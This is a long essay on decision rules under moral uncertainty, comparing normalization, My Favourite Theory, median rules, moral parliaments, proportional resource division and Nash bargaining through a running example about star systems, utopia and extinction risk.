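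| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are clearly out of the question, and Abdullah should surely choose among the other three applications as if nobody had proposed the experiments. But suppose he has even credence and equalizes the ranges. Without the experiments, the first three applications score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so he should fund disease eradication. Including the experiments increases the all-species range from 10 to 70 and changes the scores to 0.93, 0.5 and 0.91, so he should fund cash transfers. Equalizing the variances produces the same reversal.

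In the running example, with even credence, a guaranteed common-sense utopia tied with a chance p of the best feasible future for any p between 10^-22 and 0.8. Adding the option of guaranteed extinction, which is the worst on both views, breaks the tie. On the linear view, common-sense utopia now scores 10^-22/p and the gamble scores 1. On the bounded view, common-sense utopia scores 1 and the gamble scores p/0.8. The gamble has the higher total if p² is greater than 0.8 × 10^-22, so the break-even probability is about 9 × 10^-12. Equal variance gives almost the same figure. Someone who was indifferent between the two options should now prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of the best feasible future to the guaranteed utopia, only because extinction is also an option.

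Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by measuring the spread only among options that no other option beats on some view while being at least as good on all the others. This excludes both the rat experiments and guaranteed extinction, and restores the earlier verdicts. But the fix doesn't work for a broad rule that measures spread over the futures in the running example, because the best feasible future is better than every other on both views. It would be the only future left, so there would be no spread to measure.

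Another defence of a broad version is that one new application hardly changes the set of all possible options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that the result still shouldn't depend on whether that larger set contains hopeless options. The result does depend on this in the running example, where reducing extinction's prior probability from 0.2 to 0.01 and giving the difference to common-sense utopia raises the break-even probability under equal variance from 0.19 to 0.44.

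Some dependence of this kind may be unavoidable. According to the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, unless a normalization lets a single theory decide everything, it must either depend on irrelevant alternatives or sometimes choose an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative. MacAskill and colleagues admit that with the narrow version, removing a losing option can change which option wins. They consider this a smaller fault than being impossible to use.

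### Plans that are worse on every view

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) shows that the narrow version can lead a person through a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory she takes seriously. We can construct such a case from the running example.

A person has equal credence in the linear and bounded views and is about to read a new argument. She knows that it will raise her credence in one of the views to 60%, but she doesn't know which one. She also knows that the choice she then faces will depend on which view the argument supports. Each possible choice includes a gamble that ends in extinction if it fails.

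| The argument supports | Safe option | Gamble | Choice under narrow normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The linear view | 1 star system | 51% chance of 2 | Gamble |
| The bounded view | 10 star systems | 99.9% chance of 1,000 | Safe option |

With two options, normalizing the views to equal range or equal variance amounts to following the view with more credence. The linear view slightly favours the 51% gamble, and the bounded view slightly favours the ten star systems. A person with more credence in the bounded view will therefore choose the ten star systems.

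The opposite plan is to take the single star system in one case and the 99.9% gamble in the other. If the linear view is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the normalized plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 1.02 + 0.4 × 10, or about 4.6 star systems, while the opposite plan has an expected value of about 400. If the bounded view is true, the expected values are 0.80 for the normalized plan and 0.92 for the opposite plan. She can therefore tell before reading the argument that the opposite plan is better whichever view is true.

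The opposite plan is still better on both views if an independent coin toss determines which choice she faces, so the trouble does not come from letting her choice depend on the argument. Gustafsson gives a similar case to answer the suspicion that it does.

She could avoid the problem through resolute choice, sticking to the plan that was best at the start. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore new moral evidence, and that the moment when she formed the plan is not special. In choices about ordinary facts, a good plan specifies how to respond to new evidence, so following it need not mean ignoring that evidence. But she would still have to base her choices on options she no longer has, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

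A better reply is to use a broad version. If one exchange rate applies to every choice, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) never leads to a plan that is worse on every view, because a plan with lower expected value on each view also has a lower weighted sum. Gustafsson accepts that this holds for MEC even when the exchange rate is arbitrary. The sequential cases therefore count strongly against the narrow version that MacAskill and colleagues prefer, but not against a broad version with fixed weights.

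Gustafsson also objects that, without weights, the broad version's variance over all possible options is undefined for theories such as total utilitarianism. Weights based on a fundamental prior can fix this, but it seems implausible that what a person should do now depends on credences she had before she knew anything. Gustafsson cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues add the weights without justifying them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that if the weights followed a person's current credences, she could choose an option while knowing that she would afterwards wish she had chosen another. This is a reason to keep the weights fixed, but it doesn't show which fixed weights are correct. In the running example, the choice of weights could move the break-even probability from 0.62 to almost zero.

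### Real differences in stakes

Baker argues that normalization prevents fanaticism but also makes MEC entirely insensitive to intuitive differences in moral stakes. In Baker's example, someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion about taking it easy, based on the film *The Big Lebowski*. Singer's view implies that she has very strong reasons to give away much of her money and time, while Dudeism implies that she has some reason to go bowling. She should surely put much more into helping others, but if the two views get equal weight, bowling counts for as much as saving lives.

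MacAskill and colleagues can reply that they recommend variance normalization only for theories with no common scale, and that such theories have no real difference in stakes to ignore. But we seem to have no trouble comparing the stakes in Baker's example. If we can also compare stakes between the linear and bounded views, for instance by judging that the first good lives are worth the same on both, the reply gives us no reason to normalize these views.

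Another reply draws on a distinction from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. We can say that a decision is more important than usual on a given theory without comparing that theory to others, and a broad normalization preserves such differences. Suppose a person faces ten decisions, one about a large donation and nine about how to spend an evening. On Singer's view, giving is better by 10 units for the donation, and helping others is better by 1 unit on each evening. On Dudeism, taking it easy is better by 1 unit every time. If we equalize the average variance across the ten decisions, Singer's view counts three times as much as Dudeism on the donation and about a third as much on the evenings, so she should donate the money and take it easy in the evenings.

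Baker's charge of complete insensitivity is right about the narrow version in choices between two options, but too strong for the broad version. The broad version still can't represent a theory on which nothing matters very much. If Dudeism also treated the donation as ten times as important as an evening, the two views would tie on every decision, however weak Dudeism's reasons were supposed to be.

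The linear and bounded views similarly divide up decisions by scale. Suppose an agent has the prior of 0.2, 0.79 and 0.01 and even credence in the two views, and must choose between half of all reachable star systems for certain and a gamble on all of them, with extinction if it fails. She should gamble only if the chance of success is above 0.62, compared with 0.5 if she were certain of the linear view, so both views affect the result. But if the choice is between one star system for certain and a gamble on two, the required chance is 0.83, the same as if she were certain of the bounded view. It would still be 0.83 if she were 99% sure of the linear view, on which the second star system is worth as much as the first. On the linear view, a single star system is worth so little compared with the best feasible future that normalization leaves the view almost no influence over choices of this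 size.

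## Moral parliaments and shares in proportion to credence

Normalization rescales the views' values but still adds them up. Someone who thinks that sums across moral views are meaningless needs a rule that avoids them. The simplest, called *My Favourite Theory*, is to follow the most credible view. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this rule gives consistent choices over time, while its main rivals either require comparing value across theories or expose people to the moral equivalent of a money pump.

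In the running example, the break-even probability under this rule drops from 0.8 to 10^-22 when credence in the linear view passes one half. The same drop occurs under Lockhart's narrow normalization. A person whose credence rises from 49.9% to 50.1% after reading one persuasive article goes from requiring an 80% chance of the best feasible future to accepting a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction.

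In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a case that counts against My Favourite Theory even if stakes can't be compared across theories. Option A is the best on one theory and terrible on another, C is the reverse, and B is almost the best on both, judged on each theory's own scale. The rule requires a person with 51% credence in the theory that favours A to choose A, although she is certain that B is nearly as good as anything she could do. Gustafsson has since given up the rule because, like narrow normalization, it can lead to plans that are worse in expectation on every theory.

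### Medians and trimmed means

Some rules keep a common scale but limit the influence of extreme scores. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) calls a rule fanatical at a given level of credence if theories whose combined credence is no higher than that level could settle the ranking whatever the other theories imply. The paper proves that maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is fanatical at every level above zero.

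Their alternatives come from statistics, where outliers distort a mean much more than a median. The *highest median* rule ranks options by the credence-weighted median of their scores. A *trimmed mean* discards each option's highest and lowest scores, up to a fixed amount of credence at each end, then averages the rest. Szabo and colleagues prove that the median rule isn't fanatical at any level below one half. Trimming 10% from each end protects only against theories with a combined credence of up to 10%.

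A firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms illustrates how the rules differ. A utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.99 assigns −1 to the left room and −2 to the right. A deontological theory with a credence of 0.01 assigns them −10,000 and −1,000. MEC selects the right room, whose expected score is −11.98 compared with −100.99 for the left, while the median and the 10% trimmed mean both select the left.

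With only two views, the median rule follows the one with more than half the credence, so it has the same jump as My Favourite Theory. It also chooses A in Lloyd's case. Trimming 10% from each end moves the jump. If the linear and bounded views agree about the first good lives, the break-even probability stays at 0.8 until credence in the linear view passes 10%, then drops to about 5 × 10^-22.

The median does better when a person has credence in an intermediate view. Suppose she gives 40% to the linear view, 30% to a bounded view that levels off over one star system, and 30% to one that levels off over the Milky Way. The Milky Way view's scores lie in the middle, so they determine the median, and her break-even probability is about 3 × 10^-12. Szabo and colleagues concede that when one theory has more than half the credence, the median rule ignores all the others, however high their stakes.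 They suggest moderate trimming instead.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, proposed that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for support and then vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Someone with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism might give part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. The utilitarian delegates would win that concession by giving way on issues that matter less to them. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and "a bit under-determined".

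Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the moral parliament more definite rules. Each delegate has one vote on each motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Under majority voting, 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49, but with proportional chances they face a 49% risk of losing, so they have a reason to bargain.

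A person who drew lots might end up doing something she considers almost certainly wrong. Newberry and Ord therefore adopt a device from Bostrom's version, in which the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't notice the deception, though real politicians soon would.

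### One motion, step by step

Suppose a person has 60% credence in the bounded view and 40% in the linear view, so her parliament has 60 bounded and 40 linear delegates. The delegates are debating two plans. The safe plan guarantees common-sense utopia, and the ambitious plan has a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. During the negotiations, someone proposes a third plan for more cautious expansion, with a 30% chance of the best feasible future, a 55% chance of common-sense utopia and a 15% chance of extinction.

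| Plan | Linear value | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10^-22 | 0.8 |
| Ambitious | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cautious expansion | 0.3 | 0.74 |

Without a deal, the safe plan has a 60% chance of winning and the ambitious plan 40%. The linear delegates value that lottery at 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the bounded delegates at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.68. Both groups prefer cautious expansion to the lottery, so all 100 delegates have reason to vote for it. They can agree on this without knowing how a unit of value on one view compares with a unit on the other.

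More generally, if q is the linear delegates' share of the seats, both sides prefer a compromise to the lottery when the compromise is worth more than 0.5q on the linear view and more than 0.8 − 0.3q on the bounded view. These thresholds change gradually with credence. If only one delegate in a hundred were linear, a compromise would have to be worth more than 0.005 on the linear view and more than 0.797 on the bounded view.

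Newberry and Ord argue that MEC is poor at finding compromises because it selects an extreme option at most exchange rates. In the example, MEC would choose the compromise, cautious expansion, only if the linear view's stakes were between 0.3 and 1.8 times the bounded view's. If the views agree about the value of the first good lives, the ratio is 1.6 × 10^22, and MEC chooses the ambitious plan.

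They add that a parliament could choose some middling options that MEC would reject at every exchange rate, but their own voting rule makes this unlikely. If one extreme or the other always beats a compromise in a weighted sum, at least one side will prefer the lottery between the extremes and refuse the deal.

The parliament loses its advantage over My Favourite Theory if nobody can find a compromise. In a vote between only the safe and ambitious plans, the bounded delegates win by 60 to 40 and choose the safe plan. If 51 delegates were linear, the ambitious plan would win. So the break-even probability jumps at a credence of one half, as before.

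### What the parliament leaves open

Newberry and Ord's own example shows how much depends on guessing how a negotiation would go. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrate welfare matters too, 10% that clams also count, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, since nobody strongly objects to it and most strongly object to pork.

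That prediction is sensible, but no formula produces it. Many compromises could be better than the lottery for everyone, and the parliament's rules don't determine which one the delegates will choose. A theory of bargaining, such as Nash's, could determine it. Newberry and Ord reply that the parliament is a family of proposals that includes the existing rules as special cases. For example, My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power, and MEC has delegates score every option without making deals. Newberry and Ord admit that specifying the parliament completely could be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Their reply supports the parliament as a framework for comparing rules, but it doesn't settle what Kira should order.

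The parliament's response to stakes is also limited, since delegates can show how much a motion matters to them only by what they give up for it. If each motion stands alone, they can't concede a minor matter now in return for support on a major one later, and the resulting decisions can be worse on every view. A single motion covering every decision of a lifetime would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord would convene the parliament for the sorts of decisions that common sense treats as separate, which makes it usable but means delegates miss some good trades.

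### Dividing resources in proportion to credence

When a choice concerns money or other divisible resources, the chooser could give each theory a share of the resources instead of a share of the votes. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with a case they call Torn Up, in which Jane wants to give away her fortune. She should fund deworming pills for distant children according to one theory, and support local soup kitchens according to another. Under the principle they call *Proportionality*, she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. They note that the funders behind the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who have pledged billions of dollars, appear to follow this principle.

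MEC rarely recommends such a split. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when she gives everything to deworming.

In other cases, simple splitting gives either no guidance or terrible guidance. It gives none when someone must decide whether to push a man in front of a trolley. It gives terrible guidance in Mining Safari, where a flood has trapped ten giraffes in Shaft A and twenty canaries in Shaft B, and you have equal credence in two theories. On Peter Singer's theory, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and on Shelly Kagan's it counts a quarter as much.

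| Action | Singer's theory | Kagan's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence would partly block both shafts and kill every animal, the worst result on either theory.

Kaczmarek and colleagues' third case, Procreation, shows that even dividing money can be self-defeating. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If f, c and m are the shares of her savings that go to a fertility charity, a contraception charity and malaria nets, the two theories value her donations at

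10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Splitting the money evenly between fertility and contraception is worth zero per dollar on both theories, while giving it all to malaria nets is worth 3. But if the theories' representatives act separately, each does better by funding its own favourite, whatever the other does, because on its theory a dollar spent there is worth 10 and a dollar spent on nets is worth only 3.

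Kaczmarek and colleagues repair the principle by letting the representatives make contracts. In their *Moral Marketplace Theory*, each theory's representative owns a share of the resources in proportion to credence. Representatives sign a contract only if all of them gain compared with the disagreement point, where each spends its own share as it likes. If several contracts pass this test, the Nash solution determines which one they sign. In Torn Up the representatives have nothing to trade, so the split stands, but in Procreation they agree to put everything into malaria nets.

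Plant (2022) presents an earlier, less formal version of the idea in *Wheeling and dealing* and points out that such a deal can fail if one side has a much larger share than the other. If Jane has 80% credence in total utilitarianism, its representative gets 6 from separate spending and would refuse to give everything to nets for 3. A smaller deal would still help both sides. If each moves a fifth of Jane's total savings into nets, the result improves from 6 to 7.2 on total utilitarianism and from −6 to −4.8 on anti-natalism.

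When a choice can't be divided, each representative holds a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the credence in its theory. In Mining Safari, tossing a coin to decide whether to block Shaft A or Shaft B is worth 15 on Singer's theory and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to that in advance. In the trolley case they can't agree on anything, so someone with 10% credence that they should push the man would have a 10% chance of doing it. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. They offer an alternative in which the person does whatever the lottery is most likely to select, which here is not pushing.

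### Half the universe each

The linear and bounded views in the running example both favour using more star systems well, so dividing the systems between them would be pointless if they agreed about what good use is. Suppose instead that the linear view favours producing the most wellbeing from a star's energy, that the bounded view favours communities like those of common-sense utopia, and that each view counts only the star systems used in its preferred way.

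With even credence, each representative owns 5 × 10^21 star systems. The bounded representative's first ten star systems bring it within about a ten-millionth of its upper limit on value, so the rest of its share adds almost nothing. On the linear view, the future is worth 0.5, or half of what it could have been, which is just short of mostly great. If credence in the linear view were 10%, the linear value would be 0.1, even though the bounded representative could give up nearly all its star systems and lose almost no value.

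The marketplace doesn't automatically correct this. On the bounded view, more star systems are always slightly better, so its representative would lose a little by giving any away, and both sides have to benefit from a trade. The linear representative would need to offer something else in return, such as better protection for the bounded representative's first few star systems.

If the bounded view's curve instead reached its limit exactly, its representative would be indifferent about the surplus. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss this kind of indifference using the example of George, who could give his savings to a malaria charity or buy his dream car. He has some credence in Singer's demanding view and more in a common-sense view that permits either choice. They allow him to spend the common-sense share on either. That seems reasonable for a car, but the same rule would allow people to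 waste half the universe.

Newberry and Ord's parliament divides resources differently, because if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery gives one side everything. With half the seats, the bounded delegates would have an even chance of controlling the whole affectable universe. Their view values that chance at 0.5, the same as a guaranteed 0.43 of one star system, so they should accept any guaranteed share larger than that. Even with 99% of the seats, they should accept a guaranteed 2.9 star systems.

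Lloyd objects to using a lottery as the disagreement point because it penalizes theories for being averse to risk. Suppose that, on a theory with 60% credence, the value of a health budget is proportional to the square root of its share of the money. The theory's representative would accept 36% of the money for certain instead of a 60% chance of all of it. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's share should depend on its attitude to risk. In the division of the universe, however, the bounded view loses almost nothing from this penalty, which lets the linear view have nearly everything it values.

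### Tiny credences and high stakes

Proportional shares limit the influence of high-stakes theories. If someone has a one-in-a-million credence in a religion on which a donation could save a soul from hell, its representative controls a millionth of her money. Inflating the stakes doesn't help that representative in bargaining either. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies every possible deal's score under the Nash solution by ten, so the same deal still scores highest.

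The limit also applies to larger credences. Plant considers someone with 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a person-affecting view that gives priority to the poor. On total utilitarianism, reducing existential risk does hundreds of times more good than fighting poverty. If she divides her money in proportion to her credences, 40% goes to fighting poverty. According to Plant, MEC would give all of it to reducing existential risk even if her credence in total utilitarianism were only 1%.

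Giving each view a share in proportion to credence limits fanaticism but does not remove it. The linear view's representative would still spend its whole share on a 10^-21 chance of the best feasible future rather than on one well-used star system for certain. Someone with equal credence in the two views would therefore devote half of her resources to projects with such tiny chances of success, which is less than under MEC but still a large share.

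A theory with a fixed share should have more influence over the choices that matter most to it. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in which Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She gives equal credence to two theories. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. A common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

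Suppose the slight differences are worth 1 and the strong ones 10. If Jenny settles each choice by a separate coin toss, she can expect 5.5 out of a possible 11 on each theory. If she considers both choices together, the representatives can agree to let the two die and to fund work to reduce extinction risk, a combination worth 10 on each theory.

The result therefore depends on which choices she considers together. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, but nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life. This is less arbitrary than picking a scale by hand, but a person who can plan further ahead may still get different moral advice than someone with the same credences and the same future choices would.

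Jenny's theories can trade because they disagree about which of her choices is important. But a choice between common-sense utopia and an even chance of the best feasible future is important on both views. On the linear view, choosing utopia gives up nearly all the value that could be achieved, and on the bounded view, the gamble carries a 50% risk of extinction. The outcome also can't be divided in proportion to credence, because humanity either goes extinct or survives. If the representatives have no compromise plan and nothing else to trade, a lottery gives the gamble a 50% chance of being selected at any probability of success between 10^-22 and 0.8. If the person instead does whatever the lottery is most likely to select, a slight shift in her credence determines the choice, as it does under My Favourite Theory.

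## Nash bargaining between a satiable and an insatiable view

The rules of a moral parliament don't determine which of several acceptable compromises the delegates would choose. The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in 1950 that is now a standard one in bargaining theory, the study of how parties share the gains from an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's answer directly to moral theories, without the voting.

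In the running example, the bounded view is satiable because a few star systems provide almost all the value possible on that view, while the linear view is insatiable because each additional system adds as much value as the last. This difference makes it easy to divide the stars between the two views, but it doesn't help settle how much risk to take.

### The product of the gains

The model treats each theory in which a person has some credence as a party to the bargain. The parties choose from a set of options that includes every lottery over other options, so tossing a coin to decide between A and B is also an option. Each theory must have a von Neumann–Morgenstern value function, which excludes theories that rank options in a circle and theories that judge a gamble only by its worst outcome.

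The *disagreement point*, d, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A party's gain from an option a is uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(d), where uᵢ is its value function. The parties reject any option that would leave one of them worse off than d. Among the rest, the Nash solution is the option that maximizes

(u₁(a) − u₁(d))^p₁ · (u₂(a) − u₂(d))^p₂ · …,

where pᵢ is the person's credence in theory i. If she has equal credence in two theories, this means choosing the option with the highest product of the two gains. Doubling one gain then makes up for halving the other, so an option that gives either party next to nothing rarely wins.

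Nash showed that, with equal weights, only this rule meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list:

- Rescaling a party's values makes no difference.
- No available option is better than the solution for one party and at least as good for the others.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add the exponents so that credences can count.

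As in the moral marketplace, a view can't dominate the bargain through large stakes alone, because multiplying its values by a constant multiplies every option's product of gains by the same factor. Adding a constant to a view's values has no effect either, because it cancels out of the gains, so we don't need to decide where to join the two scales.

The solution also doesn't depend on how one counts theories. If a person splits her credence of 0.5 in the linear view evenly between two identical copies of it, the product contains g^0.25 · g^0.25, which equals the original g^0.5.

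The drawback is that real differences in stakes can't affect a simple choice between two options. Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable to refraining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably tell her to refrain, but the Nash solution is to eat meat with 90% probability.

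### Dividing the stars

Suppose, as before, that the two views favour different uses of a star system, and that each counts only the systems used in its preferred way. The bounded view's representative gets y systems and the linear view's representative gets the other N − y. If they fail to agree, neither gets any. With even credence, the Nash solution maximizes

(N − y) · (1 − e^(−y/k)).

Giving the bounded representative slightly more reduces the linear gain by a proportion of 1/(N − y) per system, and increases the bounded gain by a proportion of 1/(k(e^(y/k) − 1)). The product is highest where these are equal, so

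e^(y/k) = 1 + (N − y)/k, and therefore y ≈ k·ln(N/k).

With k ≈ 0.62 and N = 10^22, the bounded representative gets about 32 star systems, which brings it within 10^-22 of its upper limit. The linear representative gives up only 3 × 10^-21 of what it could have had. It would have given up half if the star systems had been divided in proportion to credence.

Raising the credence in the linear view from 1% to 99% only reduces the bounded representative's share from 35 systems to 29. The shape of the bounded view's value curve matters more. The curve x/(x + 0.25) also puts the value of one system at 0.8 of the limit, but it levels off more slowly, and with it the bounded representative gets 5 × 10^10 systems. This is still only about a tenth of the Milky Way, and both sides again get nearly everything they could want.

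The saturation scale matters most, as the next table shows for equal credence in the two views. The table gives each view's result as a fraction of what it would have if its representative controlled every star.

| Resources that achieve 0.8 of the bounded view's limit | Bounded representative's share | Result on the linear view | Result on the bounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 32 systems | almost 1 | almost 1 |
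| The Milky Way | 7.5 × 10^12 systems | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| The affectable universe | 41% of all systems | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| No limit (a second linear view) | 50% of all systems | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If both views are linear, the Nash solution divides the stars in proportion to credence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes the same pattern in trade between real groups. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and each group would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards. But two groups with different linear values would gain little from trade unless they could find a hybrid good, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

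### Choosing between utopia and a gamble

Now suppose the parties must choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a chance q of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. If they fail to agree, humanity goes extinct, so both views value the disagreement point at 0. The parties can also agree to take the gamble with some probability g and settle for utopia otherwise. Ignoring the 10^-22 that utopia is worth on the linear view, this lottery is worth gq on the linear view and 0.8 − g(0.8 − q) on the bounded view. With even credence, the product of the two is highest at

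g = 0.8/(1.6 − 2q).

This reaches 1 when q is 0.4, so the parties take the gamble outright if q is at least 0.4 and randomize if it is lower.

| Chance of the best feasible future if they gamble (q) | Probability of gambling (g) | Overall probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| One in a million | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The threshold of 0.4 equals the break-even probability under MEC when the two views have equal ranges. Below 0.4, MEC with equal ranges recommends utopia, but the Nash solution still selects the gamble at least half the time, unless the chance of the best feasible future is close to 10^-22. When that chance is one in a million, the Nash solution gives an even chance of extinction.

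Bargaining can therefore settle the dispute over how to divide the stars, but not the dispute over risk. Thirty-two star systems satisfy the bounded representative, and the linear representative loses almost nothing by giving them up. But each extra percentage point of extinction risk is as bad for the bounded representative as the one before, and the linear representative has nothing to offer in return, because more stars can't compensate for extinction.

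Credence matters much more here than in the division. With credence p in the linear view, the parties take the gamble with certainty when q is at least 0.8(1 − p). When q is much lower, they take it with a probability of about p. Someone with 1% credence in the linear view would thus accept about a 1% probability of extinction for a one-in-a-million chance of the best feasible future.

If we don't let the parties use lotteries, the result is more extreme. They then compare the product for utopia with the product for the gamble, and the break-even probability is

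(10^-22)^p · 0.8^(1−p).

This is the geometric mean of the two views' separate figures, weighted by credence. It equals 0.5 if credence in the linear view is 1%, 0.005 if it is 10%, and about 9 × 10^-12 if it is 50%. A person with equal credence in the two views would therefore give up a guaranteed utopia for a one-in-100-billion chance of the best feasible future. This happens because utopia is worth almost nothing on the linear view, and a gain close to zero makes the whole product small.

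The parties do better when a good compromise is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a case with three options, whose values on two theories are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). If the disagreement point is (0, 0), Nash bargaining selects the middle option at any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7.

In the parliament with 60 bounded and 40 linear delegates, the compromise was cautious expansion, worth 0.3 on the linear view and 0.74 on the bounded view. If disagreement leads to a lottery between the safe and ambitious plans, weighted by credence, the Nash solution is cautious expansion with certainty. If disagreement leads to extinction, the solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of cautious expansion and a one-third chance of the ambitious plan, because the bounded representative has more to lose from extinction and so has to concede more.

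### Where to put the disagreement point

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if talks fail. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose this outcome, called the disagreement point, and they find no clear reason to prefer one candidate. One candidate, which they call the *anti-utopia point*, combines the worst available result for each theory. Another is a lottery that lets each theory decide with probability equal to its credence. A third is something outside the theories, such as doing nothing.

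These choices lead to different results in the running example. The table assumes even credence.

| Disagreement point | Solution if q is one in a million | Solution if q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Toss a coin | Gamble |
| Worse of the two options for each view | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |
| Lottery in proportion to credence | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |
| Common-sense utopia | Utopia | Utopia |

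In the last row, common-sense utopia is what humanity already has or will get by default. The bounded representative can then veto any gamble with a chance of success below 0.8. If humanity were already committed to the gamble, the linear representative could veto a return to safety. Using the status quo as the disagreement point avoids an arbitrary choice, but it gives a large advantage to whichever representative already has their preferred outcome.

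The anti-utopia point also has the problem that it can depend on options nobody would choose. If q is 0.5 and the only options are utopia and the gamble, the parties toss a coin. Adding guaranteed extinction as a third option lowers the worst available result to 0 on both views, and the parties now take the gamble outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would ignore such options when looking for the worst results. They suggested the same repair for rules that equalize range or variance, so they consider the two approaches about equal on this point.

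The wrong disagreement point can also bring back fanaticism. Suppose a theory with very low credence ranks option A above option B, and a theory with high credence ranks B above A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining can still select A if disagreement would be far worse than either option according to the high-credence theory, but hardly worse than B according to the low-credence theory. The high-credence theory's representative is then in such a weak bargaining position that they will concede almost anything to secure an agreement.

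For example, suppose a person has 99% credence in a bounded view whose exponential curve continues below zero, so there is no limit to how bad things can get. If the parties fail to agree, three star systems will contain nothing but suffering. That outcome is worth −124 on the bounded view but only −3 × 10^-22 on the linear view, on the scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. The Nash solution is then to gamble on the best feasible future whenever its probability is above about 10^-21. MEC's threshold at the same credence was 5 × 10^-21, so bargaining is even more fanatical in this case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether the real cases that worry people meet their condition, partly because that depends on the choice of disagreement point.

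Greaves mentions a further problem with theories on which all outcomes are equally good. No agreement is an improvement according to such a theory, so if a person has even slight credence in it, every option's product is zero and the method gives almost no guidance. It seems reasonable to leave the theory out of the bargain, since no choice could be better or worse on it. But this rule has to be added to the Nash formula.

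### Deciding together or one at a time

The Nash solution also depends on whether a person makes several decisions together or separately, as Jenny's pair of choices showed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. They give her choices the values below. The first number in each cell is the value on total utilitarianism, and the second is the value on common-sense morality.

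| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny tosses a separate coin for each choice, the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both choices together, she reduces extinction risk and lets two die, which is worth 9 on both theories. With the numbers in the table, MEC recommends that combination whether she considers the choices separately or together.

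Nobody could work out a single bargain over a lifetime of decisions, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable method must give similar answers for many ways of dividing up a person's decisions. They argue that the Nash solution does not meet this requirement.

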